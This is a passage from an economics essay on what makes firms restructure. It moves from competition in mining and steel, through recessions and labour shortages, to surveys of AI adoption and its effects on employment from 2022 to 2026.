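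One Australian mine, Robe River, was an exception. Its new owners replaced the senior managers and, in July 1986, abruptly abolished restrictive work practices, although the mine was in no danger. The union and the regional government resisted for some months, but the new managers mostly won. Output rose by about 75% over the next five years, and output per hour tripled. New owners could evidently force the change without an outside competitor, but no other Australian mine followed for many years.

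### Steel: mostly replacement

The steelmakers that bought the mines' ore changed much more slowly. Traditional integrated mills make iron from ore in a blast furnace and then turn it into steel. Minimills melt scrap in an electric furnace and can be efficient at a much smaller size. *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) follows American steel plants through census records from 1963 to 2002. Over roughly that period, the industry's employment fell from 500,000 to 100,000, and annual output per worker rose from 260 tons to 1,100.

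Christensen used minimills as an example of disruption, and their early progress fits his account. They began with low-quality products such as the bars that reinforce concrete. Their share of hot-rolled bar, which includes these among other products, rose from 24% in 1977 to 40% in 1982 and 81% in 2002. In sheet steel, which needs higher quality, they still had only about 15% of the market in 1997. Bars were a poor business for integrated mills but not for minimills, which on average earned higher returns on capital.

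Total factor productivity in the steel industry rose by 22% over the period. Minimills were about 7.5% more productive than integrated mills on average, so the shift of output to them was enough to raise the industry's productivity. In Collard-Wexler and De Loecker's detailed calculation, this shift accounted for 23% of the growth, though their abstract puts it at a third. Minimills also improved their own methods.

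Productivity at the integrated mills, the incumbents, rose by 24%, faster than at the minimills, and by 2002 they had caught up. Most of this rise came from changes in which plants produced the steel, so it is weak evidence that competition made the incumbents reorganise. Output moving towards the better integrated plants contributed 11.3 percentage points, and entry and exit contributed 3.8. Improvement inside continuing plants contributed the other 9.3. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker say that improvements at integrated plants did not drive the recovery, which is a little strong given the 9.3 points.

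Integrated plants that made bars competed directly with minimills, and many closed. Plants that specialised in sheet were more likely to last until 2002, although the estimate for integrated mills alone is imprecise because it covers only 78 plants. Few plants changed what they made, and none converted from an integrated mill to a minimill. This complicates Christensen's account, because a manager at an integrated mill that made bars could have seen the threat and still had no good way to convert the plant.

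About 9% of steel firms, however, owned both minimills and integrated mills, and those firms produced 43% of the industry's output. When such a firm expanded its minimills and closed an old integrated mill, it was restructuring, but plant-level figures count this as replacement.

### Retail: new stores instead of better ones

The same problem of plants and firms is even larger in retail. American retailers reorganised on a massive scale in the 1990s, helped by better systems for tracking stock. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, used data on individual stores and found that virtually all the growth in labour productivity came from productive new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed, rather than from stores that stayed open.

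An earlier version of the study, *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, adds that much of the shift between stores happened within the same firm. An existing chain could open stores designed around the new systems and close its old ones. Similarly, American manufacturers in the 1920s got the most out of electric motors by building new factories. For an incumbent, opening a new site may be easier than reorganising one where people already work.

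These figures show where productivity grew, but they don't establish that new stores caused old ones to close. They may also understate how hard the surviving stores tried to adapt. If a store loses customers to a new rival and cuts staff at the same rate, its output per worker stays flat, even if its managers changed a lot to keep it open.

### Chinese imports: improvement in Europe, retreat in America

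Most of these cases concern a single industry, so it is hard to know how far they generalise. Bloom and colleagues studied manufacturers in 12 European countries between 1996 and 2007, as Chinese imports grew. They asked whether firms in industries more exposed to these imports took out more patents, used more computers per worker and became more productive.

Imports also respond to what domestic firms do, since a firm that improves may keep Chinese goods out. To avoid this problem, Bloom and colleagues used the removal of European quotas on textiles and clothing after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The quotas dated back to bargaining in the 1950s and 1960s and varied almost arbitrarily across products, covering 77% of cotton fabric products but 2% of wool fabric ones. After they ended, Chinese imports of the affected products rose by 240% on average.

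Across all industries, a rise of 10 percentage points in China's share of imports was associated with 3.2% more patents at surviving firms and 3.6% fewer jobs. Firms with weak technology shrank and closed more than the others. The job losses came immediately, while the largest effect on patents took about three years to appear. Bloom and colleagues attributed about 14% of Europe's growth in patents per worker from 2000 to 2007 to Chinese competition. About 5 of those 14 points came from change inside firms, and the other 9 came from closures and from jobs moving to more inventive firms. Change inside firms accounted for most of the effect on total factor productivity, at nearly 10 of about 13.5 points.

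The patent result has not held up well. Campbell and Mau (2019), in *Trade Induced Technological Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that patents per textile firm fell by about 96% whether or not a quota had protected the firm's products. The firms that faced Chinese competition seemed to do better partly because of how Bloom and colleagues calculated the change. Many firms have no patents in a given year, and zero has no logarithm, so they added one to each firm's count before taking logs. Firms without quotas fell from nearly three patents a year to 0.11, and firms with quotas fell from about one to 0.04. Adding one to each of these numbers turns the declines into 72% and 48%.

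The effect disappeared when Campbell and Mau controlled for either firms' initial number of patents or existing trends. The link between Chinese competition and total factor productivity held up better, though it failed some of their tests. They found no link with profits or value added per worker.

American evidence points the other way. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, matched three decades of US patents to the companies that owned them. In industries more exposed to imports, firms' sales, profits and research spending fell, and so did their patents. The decline was larger at firms that were already less profitable. In a 2016 version of the study, Autor and colleagues concluded that these firms responded mainly by scaling back their operations worldwide.

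The fall in American patenting is roughly what we would expect from the replacement example if the entrant comes whatever the incumbent does. A firm can't keep Chinese goods out of a whole market by patenting something, and it has less profit to spend on trying. But patents are a poor measure of restructuring. The Minnesota mines doubled their output per hour without inventing anything important, so a count of their patents would have missed the change. The fall in patenting is good evidence that competition can weaken firms' ability to invest, but much weaker evidence about whether they reorganised the work they kept.

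### Firms that can catch up and firms that can't

Part of the disagreement may come from averaging together firms in very different positions. *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2009) compared British industries close to the technological frontier with industries far behind it. When more foreign firms set up new operations in an advanced industry, incumbents' productivity and patenting later grew faster, but this did not happen in lagging industries. Because foreign firms might choose to invest in industries that are about to do well anyway, Aghion and colleagues relied on Thatcher-era policy reforms that changed how easy it was to enter.

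Their explanation is that an incumbent's response depends on whether one improvement is enough to hold off an entrant. Suppose an entrant can make a product for 50, and an incumbent can cut its own costs by 10. An incumbent with costs of 60 can match the entrant and may keep its market, but one with costs of 80 can only get down to 70 and still loses. Without the threat of entry, the high-cost firm might have made the improvement because it would have benefited from the savings for years. An entrant would cut those years short, so the threat gives the firm less reason to improve.

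*Entry and Productivity Growth*, an earlier study by much the same team, found that foreign entry raised the productivity growth of British incumbents on average. That average is not much use to an individual firm, which needs to know which group it belongs to.

### When competition changed the incumbents

The cost gap had to be large for established firms to respond. Brazilian ore went from over 20% more expensive than local ore to over 20% cheaper, whereas Inland's new mine had no obvious cost advantage and prompted no change. Bloom and colleagues found that imports from other rich countries had little or no effect on European firms' technology. But a gap can also be too large to close. Incumbents seem to have been most likely to reorganise when they would otherwise have lost their market and had a realistic chance of keeping it by reorganising.

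Customers also had to be able to switch to the new competitor. Steelmakers could buy Brazilian pellets instead of Minnesotan ones, and builders could use a minimill's bars. European clothing retailers had wanted more Chinese goods for years, but quotas stopped them from buying more. None of these studies compares similar firms whose customers could and could not switch, so this condition rests more on common sense than on measurement. Still, it is hard to see how a cheaper rival could put pressure on a firm whose customers couldn't leave.

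Schmitz gives most weight to the threat to an industry's survival. Between 1980 and 1988, labour productivity rose by 103% in American iron ore mining and 63% in steel, even though steelmakers had much more new technology available. Steel companies were in serious trouble, but nobody doubted that the industry would survive in some form. In the car industry, restrictive work rules lasted longest where imports were least threatening, such as in plants that assembled large cars and trucks. Schmitz also notes that America's largest railways barely loosened their work rules after deregulation, and infers that they can't have faced much more competition. That inference is circular unless someone measures the competition separately. Competition may also make managers cut slack they would otherwise tolerate, and this effect is difficult to distinguish from the effect of a threat to the firm's survival.

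How an established firm changed depended heavily on what the change required. The mines needed new agreements about who did what, which they could make within a few years and with the people and machines they had. An integrated steel mill would have needed a different furnace, inputs and scale, so most of the adjustment in steel came through closures over decades. A threat to survival gives a firm a reason to restructure, but it doesn't provide the money to do so and may reduce what the firm has.

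Even in the iron ore case, some of the improvement may have come from a slump rather than from competition. The mines lost half their output at almost the same time that Brazilian ore became a threat, and an idle mine loses little production by reorganising. The steel industry went through the same slump and improved less, which suggests that the slump was not the whole explanation. But the two industries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much the slump and competition each contributed.

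## Recessions and labour shortages as triggers for automation

The Minnesota mines reorganised after they had lost half their output, when an idle furnace cost them little. Some economists describe recessions in general this way, using "pit stop" models. Firms prefer to reorganise when they have few orders to lose, just as a racing driver prefers to change tyres while the whole field is moving slowly. Labour shortages can also make firms automate, because they make it more expensive to carry on as before.

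### What a slump does to the decision

In the earlier example of a department with 1,000 employees, the changeover cost $10 million in lost profit during a slump, instead of $30 million. Waiting for better AI still had an advantage, but a smaller one.

A slump can change a firm's decision if the firm expects less from next year's AI. The table shows the same department if AI will be able to do 60% of the work next year, as assumed earlier, or only 50%. Both plans end after year five.

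| Value today | AI can do 60% next year | AI can do 50% next year |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a year | $76.8m | $53.7m |
| Act now, normal demand | $36.1m | $36.1m |
| Act now, in a slump | $56.1m | $56.1m |

In the 50% case, the firm would wait in an ordinary year but restructure in a slump. Recessions should therefore bring forward changes that were already nearly worth making, and have less effect where firms expect much better AI soon.

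The slump also has to be short to give the firm much more reason to restructure now. If demand is still weak next year, the changeover will be cheap then too, and the slump adds less than $2 million to the benefit of acting now. A firm whose sales have just fallen may also struggle to find $40 million for the redesign.

### Routine jobs disappear in steps

*Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2012) separates routine jobs, in which people mostly follow set procedures, from the rest. Secretaries, bank tellers and machine operators have routine jobs, while programmers, managers and care workers don't. Routine jobs fell from about 56% of American employment in 1982 to 42% in 2017. Their number relative to the population was roughly steady until the late 1980s, then fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 2017. A 2018 revision of the paper found that 88% of this fall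 happened during the period's three recessions or within six months of them. Those months made up about a fifth of the period.

Routine workers had always suffered most of the job losses in recessions, but they used to get the jobs back. After the recessions that ended in 1970, 1975 and 1982, routine employment began to recover within seven months. After those that ended in 1991, 2001 and 2009, it was still lower two years later. Total employment took 17 to 23 months to start growing again after these later recessions, although output recovered at once. Jaimovich and Siu estimated that it would have taken only five to seven months if routine jobs had recovered as they used to. Assuming the same for manufacturing jobs alone shortened the delay much less, so factory job losses don't fully explain the pattern.

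Routine employment could fall in recessions and fail to recover even if firms automated at a steady pace. Suppose firms automate 1% of routine jobs every year. A recession temporarily removes another 5%, and employers restore these at 1% a year over the next five years. Employment then falls by 6% in the recession year and stays flat for five years, because each year's rehiring offsets that year's automation. The lack of recoveries in routine employment is therefore good evidence that something was permanently reducing the demand for routine workers, but much weaker evidence about when firms restructured.

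Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2018), in *Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain?*, modelled how much a recession might add to such a trend. In their model, a firm that tries to adopt a new technology produces nothing for a year and has about a one-in-three chance of success. It also needs skilled staff and equipment, which are both cheaper in a recession. More firms therefore try when demand is weak.

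Kopytov and colleagues fitted the model to American data and simulated a shock the size of the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. Routine jobs' share of employment fell by 1.43 percentage points in a year, compared with 0.61 points without the shock. The actual fall was 1.90 points. But even without the recession, the model reached the share that the United States had in 2012. In the model, the recession brought the change forward by a few years but made little difference to the long-run trend.

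The model assumes that firms must stop production to change over, so its fit with the data is only indirect evidence that this is why they restructure in recessions. Kopytov and colleagues also cite research showing that Spanish manufacturers were more likely to reorganise production in downturns. In the United States, spending on software and information-processing equipment held up much better after 2008 than investment as a whole, as we would expect if some firms were using the slump to modernise.

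### What employers asked for after 2008

Comparing places is a better way to separate the effect of a recession from a national trend. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2016) did this with nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 381 American metropolitan areas, posted in 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. Hershbein and Kahn predicted how badly the recession would affect each area from its earlier mix of industries and each industry's national job losses. They preferred this to actual local job losses, which could partly result from employers changing the skills they wanted.

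Between 2007 and 2010, the share of job advertisements that asked for a particular level of education rose by 5.4 percentage points more in a hard-hit area, at the 90th percentile, than in a mildly affected one, at the 10th. The average share in 2007 was 34%. The share that asked for experience, which averaged 32% in 2007, rose by 5.0 points more in the hard-hit area. Requests for cognitive skills and for computer skills each rose by about 2 points more.

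By 2015, unemployment in the harder-hit and less affected areas had converged, but 76% of the effect on education requirements and 85% of the effect on experience requirements remained. Detroit and Pittsburgh are typical examples. In 2007, about a third of job advertisements in each city stated an education requirement. By 2010, that share had risen nearly 10 percentage points more in Detroit, where the recession was much worse, than in Pittsburgh, and Detroit's requirements were still high in 2015.

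Employers in hard-hit areas also bought more computers. By 2012, they had added about 1.5 more computers per pre-recession employee than employers elsewhere. That seems too many for an ordinary office, and a few extreme values account for part of it. Hershbein and Kahn still found a smaller effect after removing those values. Firms that invested more in computers also raised their skill requirements more.

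The effect on jobs depended on the kind of work. In routine manual jobs, such as those on production lines, employment in hard-hit areas fell relative to other areas and stayed lower. Employment in clerical, administrative and sales jobs did not fall relative to other areas, but employers wanted workers with more skills, and wages rose modestly. This comparison between areas doesn't rule out a national decline in office jobs, but it suggests that firms can respond to a recession by changing office work as well as by cutting it.

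Nearly half of the rise in requirements came from firms that advertised jobs both before and after the recession. Another large part came from new advertisers replacing ones that had stopped. Some of those that stopped may just have frozen hiring, but others had probably closed, so some of the change probably came from one firm replacing another, as in steel and retail.

Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020) offer a simpler explanation in *Upskilling*, that employers raise their job requirements when workers are easier to find. They found that requirements rose more in states and occupations where more workers became available. To check that labour supply was the cause, they also studied troop withdrawals, which added job-seekers for reasons unrelated to local employers' technology.

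Hershbein and Kahn reply that requirements stayed high after workers became scarcer again. On average, 60 to 70% of a firm's increase in requirements between 2007 and 2010 remained in 2015. Opportunism probably explains some of the early increase, but it is a less natural explanation for the computers or for requirements that lasted years into the recovery.

### Whether other countries show the same pattern

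Technology replaced routine work across the developed world, so if it caused America's slow job recoveries, other countries should have had them too. Graetz and Michaels (2016), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Their results for the United States broadly agreed with Jaimovich and Siu's. Across the 17 countries, however, output recovered more slowly after 1985 while employment did not recover significantly more slowly. Industries with more routine work had deeper recessions both before and after 1985, but their job recoveries did not get worse. In the 2017 version, Graetz and Michaels reported the same for industries more exposed to robots.

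In 14 European countries, however, Jaimovich and Siu found that before 1990, employment grew in the year after a recession by an average of 1.44 times the employment lost in the recession. After 1990, it fell further, by 0.73 times the original loss. But they lacked comparable data on occupations, so they couldn't show that routine jobs were responsible. Graetz and Michaels compared industries, so they may have missed changes in the mix of jobs within each one. Neither study shows whether the American pattern holds in other countries.

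Slow job growth is also an imperfect measure of restructuring, because a firm can reorganise its work and retrain its staff without cutting many jobs, especially where dismissing people is difficult. The international evidence therefore counts more against the claim that recessions turn automation into lasting job losses than against the claim that firms reorganise during them. Graetz and Michaels suggest that the explanation may lie in American institutions. One possibility they cite is that weaker unions have made it easier for firms to replace workers in a recession.

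### When the workers leave

Recessions make workers easier to find, but sudden labour shortages have also led employers to automate. AT&T's shortage of operators built up over years, so its effect is hard to isolate. Two shortages in American farming developed much faster.

In 1927 the Mississippi River flooded large parts of the American South, where white landowners relied on low-wage Black workers. Hornbeck and Naidu (2014), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared flooded counties with similar ones nearby. Many Black residents left the flooded counties immediately, although landowners tried to stop them, and the loss of population lasted. Over time, landowners there modernised their farms and came to use more capital than those in the counties that had not flooded.

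Cheap labour had apparently made the older methods worth keeping. But the loss of workers may not explain all of the modernisation, because the flood also destroyed buildings and equipment that owners would have had to replace anyway. The modernisation took years, even though the workers left at once.

The second case was the end of the Bracero programme, under which Mexican labourers did seasonal work on American farms. The US government ended it in December 1964, excluding almost half a million workers, in the hope of raising pay and employment for American farm workers. In a 2018 study, Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel compared states that had relied on the programme with states that hadn't, and found no detectable effect on farm wages or on the employment of American workers.

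Farmers had instead adjusted by mechanising or producing less. Engineers had already developed a mechanical tomato harvester, and plant breeders had produced a tomato that ripened evenly and was tough enough for the machine to pick. But few Californian growers used the harvester while braceros were available. By the end of the 1960s, machines picked nearly all the state's tomatoes for processing. Growers of crops such as asparagus and strawberries had no comparable machine and produced less.

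The loss of workers led to automation only where the technology was ready, which for tomatoes required both a harvesting machine and a tomato variety suited to it. Similarly, a firm that can't fill a vacancy has a strong reason to restructure if AI can do the work and the firm can adapt the surrounding jobs. If AI can't do the work, the firm may have to do less of it.

### Forced experiments

Some shocks change behaviour mainly by making people try something they could have tried before. In February 2014 a two-day strike closed many London Underground stations, so commuters had to find other routes. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems tracked them through travel-card records and reported in 2017 that about one in twenty of the affected commuters kept to a new route after the strike. The old routes were available again, so these commuters had probably been using a worse route without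 knowing it. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more.

This is closer to inertia than to rational delay, because the strike did not permanently change how good each route was. But a commuter can easily try a new route alone, while a firm has to change many people's work at once, so the pandemic is a better comparison.

In 2020 whole organisations had to start working from home together. Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis surveyed more than 30,000 Americans and estimated in 2021 that 20% of full workdays would take place at home after the pandemic, compared with 5% before. They found that working from home had gone better than people expected and now carried less stigma. Firms and employees had also invested in the equipment and skills it required. Much of the software had been available for years, but few firms had had a reason to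 try it with everyone at once.

However, working from home mostly changed where people worked, and a firm could adopt it without deciding whose job to cut. There is also no obvious event that would force firms to try AI in the same way, though a hiring freeze may come closest. If a team can't replace someone who leaves, it has to test whether AI can do part of that person's work, and the firm finds out without dismissing anyone.

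### Forecasts for the next recession

In August 2025 Murat Tasci, an economist at JPMorgan, warned that AI might displace large numbers of office workers in the next American recession. He was mainly concerned about non-routine office jobs, such as those of engineers, designers and lawyers (Ma, 2025, *This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers*). Earlier recessions did these jobs little harm. They now account for nearly 45% of American employment, up from 30% in the early 1980s, so if they recovered slowly, far more people would be affected than in the past.

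Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge of millions* quotes Tasci's argument that automation becomes cheaper in a recession because the production a firm gives up to automate is worth less. The pit stop models rest on the same reasoning.

Tasci also found it "ominous" that, for the first time, people from non-routine office jobs made up a larger share of the unemployed than people from non-routine manual jobs, such as food preparation and personal care. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a group that grows from 30% to 45% of the workforce will make up about 50% more of the unemployed even if each member's risk of losing a job stays the same.

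David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called predictions of mass job loss overhyped. According to Ma, he argued that people still had to give AI systems context and detailed prompts, and then check the results. That was a reasonable objection to predictions of immediate mass layoffs, but it depends on how much supervision AI needs, which can change a lot before the next recession.

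The economist Gad Levanon made a similar forecast in *Technology Moves Gradually. Job Losses Often Don't* (Labor Matters, May 2026). American manufacturers cut roughly 7 million jobs between 1979 and 2010, mostly during and soon after recessions. Office and administrative jobs fell by more than 2 million during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009, and declined much less in between. The manufacturing figures are a less certain precedent for AI, because Chinese competition also contributed to the losses after 2001.

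Levanon put more weight on how layoffs look than on lost production. In good times, layoffs damage morale and reputation, and no firm wants to be the first to announce them. A recession gives executives an excuse for cuts they were already considering. If lost production is the main obstacle, the firms that restructure should mostly be those whose own sales have fallen, but if executives mainly need an excuse, firms with healthy sales should make cuts too.

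Both forecasts rely on precedents in which the technology was more mature. By 2008 the personal computer had been on sale for about thirty years, and firms had little reason to wait for a much better one. Many firms now expect AI to improve substantially within a year, so they are closer to the 60% case in the table, in which waiting was still the better choice even in a slump. A recession would probably have more effect on work that AI can already do well, because another year of progress would add little there.

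The United States does not appear to have had a recession in the months after Tasci's forecast. When Levanon wrote in May 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research, whose committee dates American recessions, had identified none since the two-month recession of early 2020. The Labor Matters essay also treats the next recession as still to come. But the committee often takes many months to decide, and it announced the start of the Great Recession a year after it began, so a recession that began in the second half of 2026 might not yet be official.

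The forecast that a recession will make firms automate remains untested. Job cuts attributed to AI outside a recession don't confirm it, though they suggest that some employers are willing to cut jobs without one. The 2020 recession is a poor test too, because it came before ChatGPT and mostly hurt restaurants, hotels and other in-person businesses. A fall in office employment during the next recession won't by itself show that the recession made firms automate, since steady automation could produce the same fall. A better test would be to compare areas by how hard the recession hit them, as Hershbein and Kahn did, and see whether office jobs that AI can do stay scarcer in the hard-hit areas after output recovers.

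## 2022 to 2026: large firms use AI but keep their structure

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2026 about two in five large American firms were using AI somewhere in the business, but surveys earlier that year found that it had changed staff numbers at very few firms.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses. It asks whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) averages the results for each size of firm over the six surveys up to early October 2026.

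| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The share among the largest firms was about 30% in February 2026, so it rose by roughly ten percentage points in eight months. Older figures aren't comparable because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". A manufacturer that used AI only to write job advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), the share of all firms reporting AI use jumped from about 10% to about 18% when the wording changed. The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order and now asks about "Super Intelligence", so the next figures may not be comparable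 either.

The question also counts firms as users even if they barely use AI. A bank with 50,000 staff would qualify if one team used AI once in the fortnight.

### Why other surveys give higher figures

In the Census survey ending on 4 October 2026, 24.6% of all American businesses reported using AI, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Other surveys give figures as high as nine in ten, mostly because they cover different people and count different things.

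Executives report far more AI use than the Census Bureau finds. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. By this measure, 78% of firms in the United States used AI, while the Census figure at the time was about 18%.

Weighting explains part of the gap. The Census figure weights every firm equally, while Yotzov and colleagues' American figure gives more weight to firms with more employees. For example, an economy might have 90 firms with 10 employees each and 10 firms with 1,000 each. If 20% of the small firms and 40% of the large ones use AI, 22% of all firms use it, but those firms employ 38% of the workers. Bonney and colleagues found that weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%.

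Differences in the survey questions probably explain much of the remaining gap. Executives chose from a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, and the question wasn't limited to use within a two-week period. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used something on the list, but only 41% used language models to generate text.

Surveys of workers also include AI use that employers aren't involved in. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use as "widespread but shallow", because people use it in many occupations, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers do.

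According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), payment records from Ramp show that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Ramp is a payments company, and its customers are not a random sample of American firms. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, describes a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

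The Census figures are the best guide to how many firms of each size use AI, but they don't measure how much each firm uses it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) did most of the analysis for *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* in June 2026 and concluded that most firms were not using AI very intensively, if at all.

### What executives have seen and what they expect

In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee. On average, they thought AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29% and left employment unchanged.

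Census Bureau survey results are similar. Tabarrok reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest reported increases and reductions in almost equal numbers. Large and small firms gave similar answers.

Executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, or seven jobs in a firm of 1,000. American executives predicted a cut of 1.2% and British ones 1.4%. In Britain, where Yotzov and colleagues could examine the forecasts in detail, executives at larger firms expected bigger cuts. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

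Some firms could be planning major restructuring even though the average expected cut is small. Executives chose from five broad answers, and Yotzov and colleagues counted any expected cut of more than 5% as 7.5%. About 8% of firms gave that answer. If those firms were planning to cut a fifth of their staff, the average expected cut would be 1.7%, not 0.7%.

Yotzov and colleagues also asked some of the British firms that expected to cut jobs how they would do it. The firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. Shrinking this way can take years, and a firm may not announce any layoffs.

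In early 2025, British executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over three years, and less than a year later they expected a cut of 1.4%. Three-year forecasts about a new technology deserve some scepticism.

### Denmark: chatbots, pay and hours

Executives may not know exactly how AI has affected their payroll. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) examines the effect by linking a late-2024 survey of Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The survey covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed especially useful, such as accounting, customer support and software development, across 7,000 workplaces.

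Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024 the average effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also showed no unusual change in employment, hiring or departures.

At employers that encouraged chatbot use, bought a company version and provided training, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 28% used one every day. But only 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.

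Most users (85%) spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Chatbots also created work. Checking AI's output and ensuring compliance with rules on its use made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described. Some teachers had to detect homework written by AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used chatbots reported extra work because of them.

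Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used US payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but workplaces that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. Some employers may have hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to do the work later, but the decline alone is not evidence that AI was already doing it.

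More recent Danish data do show an effect, but only in smaller firms. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further behind its earlier trend than employment at firms that had not adopted AI. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, and was due to reduced hiring, not layoffs.

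In those results, employment was 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7% below trend in other occupations, which makes AI a plausible cause. But firms that adopted AI after a period of fast growth might have slowed down anyway. The two Danish studies don't necessarily conflict, because Humlum and Vestergaard measured chatbot use specifically and their records end about a year earlier.

### Why a faster task need not mean fewer staff

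Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a business customer's claim, in five steps.

| Step | Days | Hours of staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Record the claim | 1 | 1 |
| Read the documents and write an assessment | 2 | 6 |
| Get records from other departments | 3 | 1 |
| Get a senior manager's approval | 3 | 1 |
| Pay the customer | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** |

AI then cuts the assessment from two days to one. The whole claim now takes nine days instead of ten, which is only 10% shorter. In general, if a step takes up a share *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times as fast, the process takes 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of its former time. Here *s* is 0.2, so even an instant assessment would leave the customer waiting eight days.

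The insurer saves more in staff time, three hours out of ten, but the saving falls to two hours if someone has to spend an hour checking the AI's assessment. If the senior manager does the checking, each claim takes two hours of the manager's time instead of one. A manager who was already fully occupied can then approve only half as many claims, so the insurer processes claims more slowly than before, even though each assessment is faster.

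Something similar has happened in software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of engineers' work at 718 firms as the firms adopted AI coding assistants and, later, AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps with less supervision. Both made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software firms produced or to employment. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which engineers check a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision.

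A bottleneck explains why output doesn't rise, but not fully why headcount stays the same. If approvals limit the insurer to 100 claims a week, it needs fewer hours from its assessors than before. To benefit, it has to employ fewer assessors or train some of them to approve claims. Otherwise, the assessors will probably fill the time with other work, as most Danish chatbot users did.

The other steps are often slow for reasons that a better model doesn't remove. The insurer may not let an AI system read records that contain medical details. The manager's approval also settles who is responsible if a payment is wrong. According to Lee, the factors that decide how firms use a capable system include data availability, rules on AI use and the quality that later steps require. By late 2024 only about 6% of the employers in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey banned chatbots, but bans persisted in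 some occupations that handle sensitive data, such as financial advice, or need high accuracy, such as law.

Firms may stop checking AI's work more suddenly than they started. Suppose an insurer can check a claim for $30, the check catches every error, and each missed error costs $2,000. If the AI is wrong on 2% of claims, skipping the check loses an average of $40 per claim, so the insurer should check them all. If the error rate falls to 1%, the average loss is only $20, and the insurer should stop checking. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore eliminate all the checking work, unless a rare error could be costly enough to justify keeping it.

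### Tools that fit the old process and tools that need a new one

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish "point solutions" from "system solutions". A point solution, like the insurer's faster assessment, improves one task and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. A system solution changes how the tasks fit together.

For example, the insurer could let AI read the other departments' records directly, and pay claims under $5,000 without prior approval, auditing a sample afterwards. If the records then arrive at once, those claims would take three days instead of nine. But the claims department can't make these changes unless the IT department opens the records, the lawyers accept the risk and the finance department releases money without a manager's signature.

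In a 2024 paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain why even a good AI tool can cause problems elsewhere in a firm. AI lets people adapt each decision to circumstances, so their decisions vary more and are harder for others to predict. A shop that uses AI to change its orders every day gains little if its warehouse can deliver only the same quantities each week. The firm can make ordering less dependent on delivery, perhaps by holding more stock, which makes AI easier to add but gives up some of the benefit of coordinating the two. Or it can redesign ordering and delivery together, which is harder but may be worth more.

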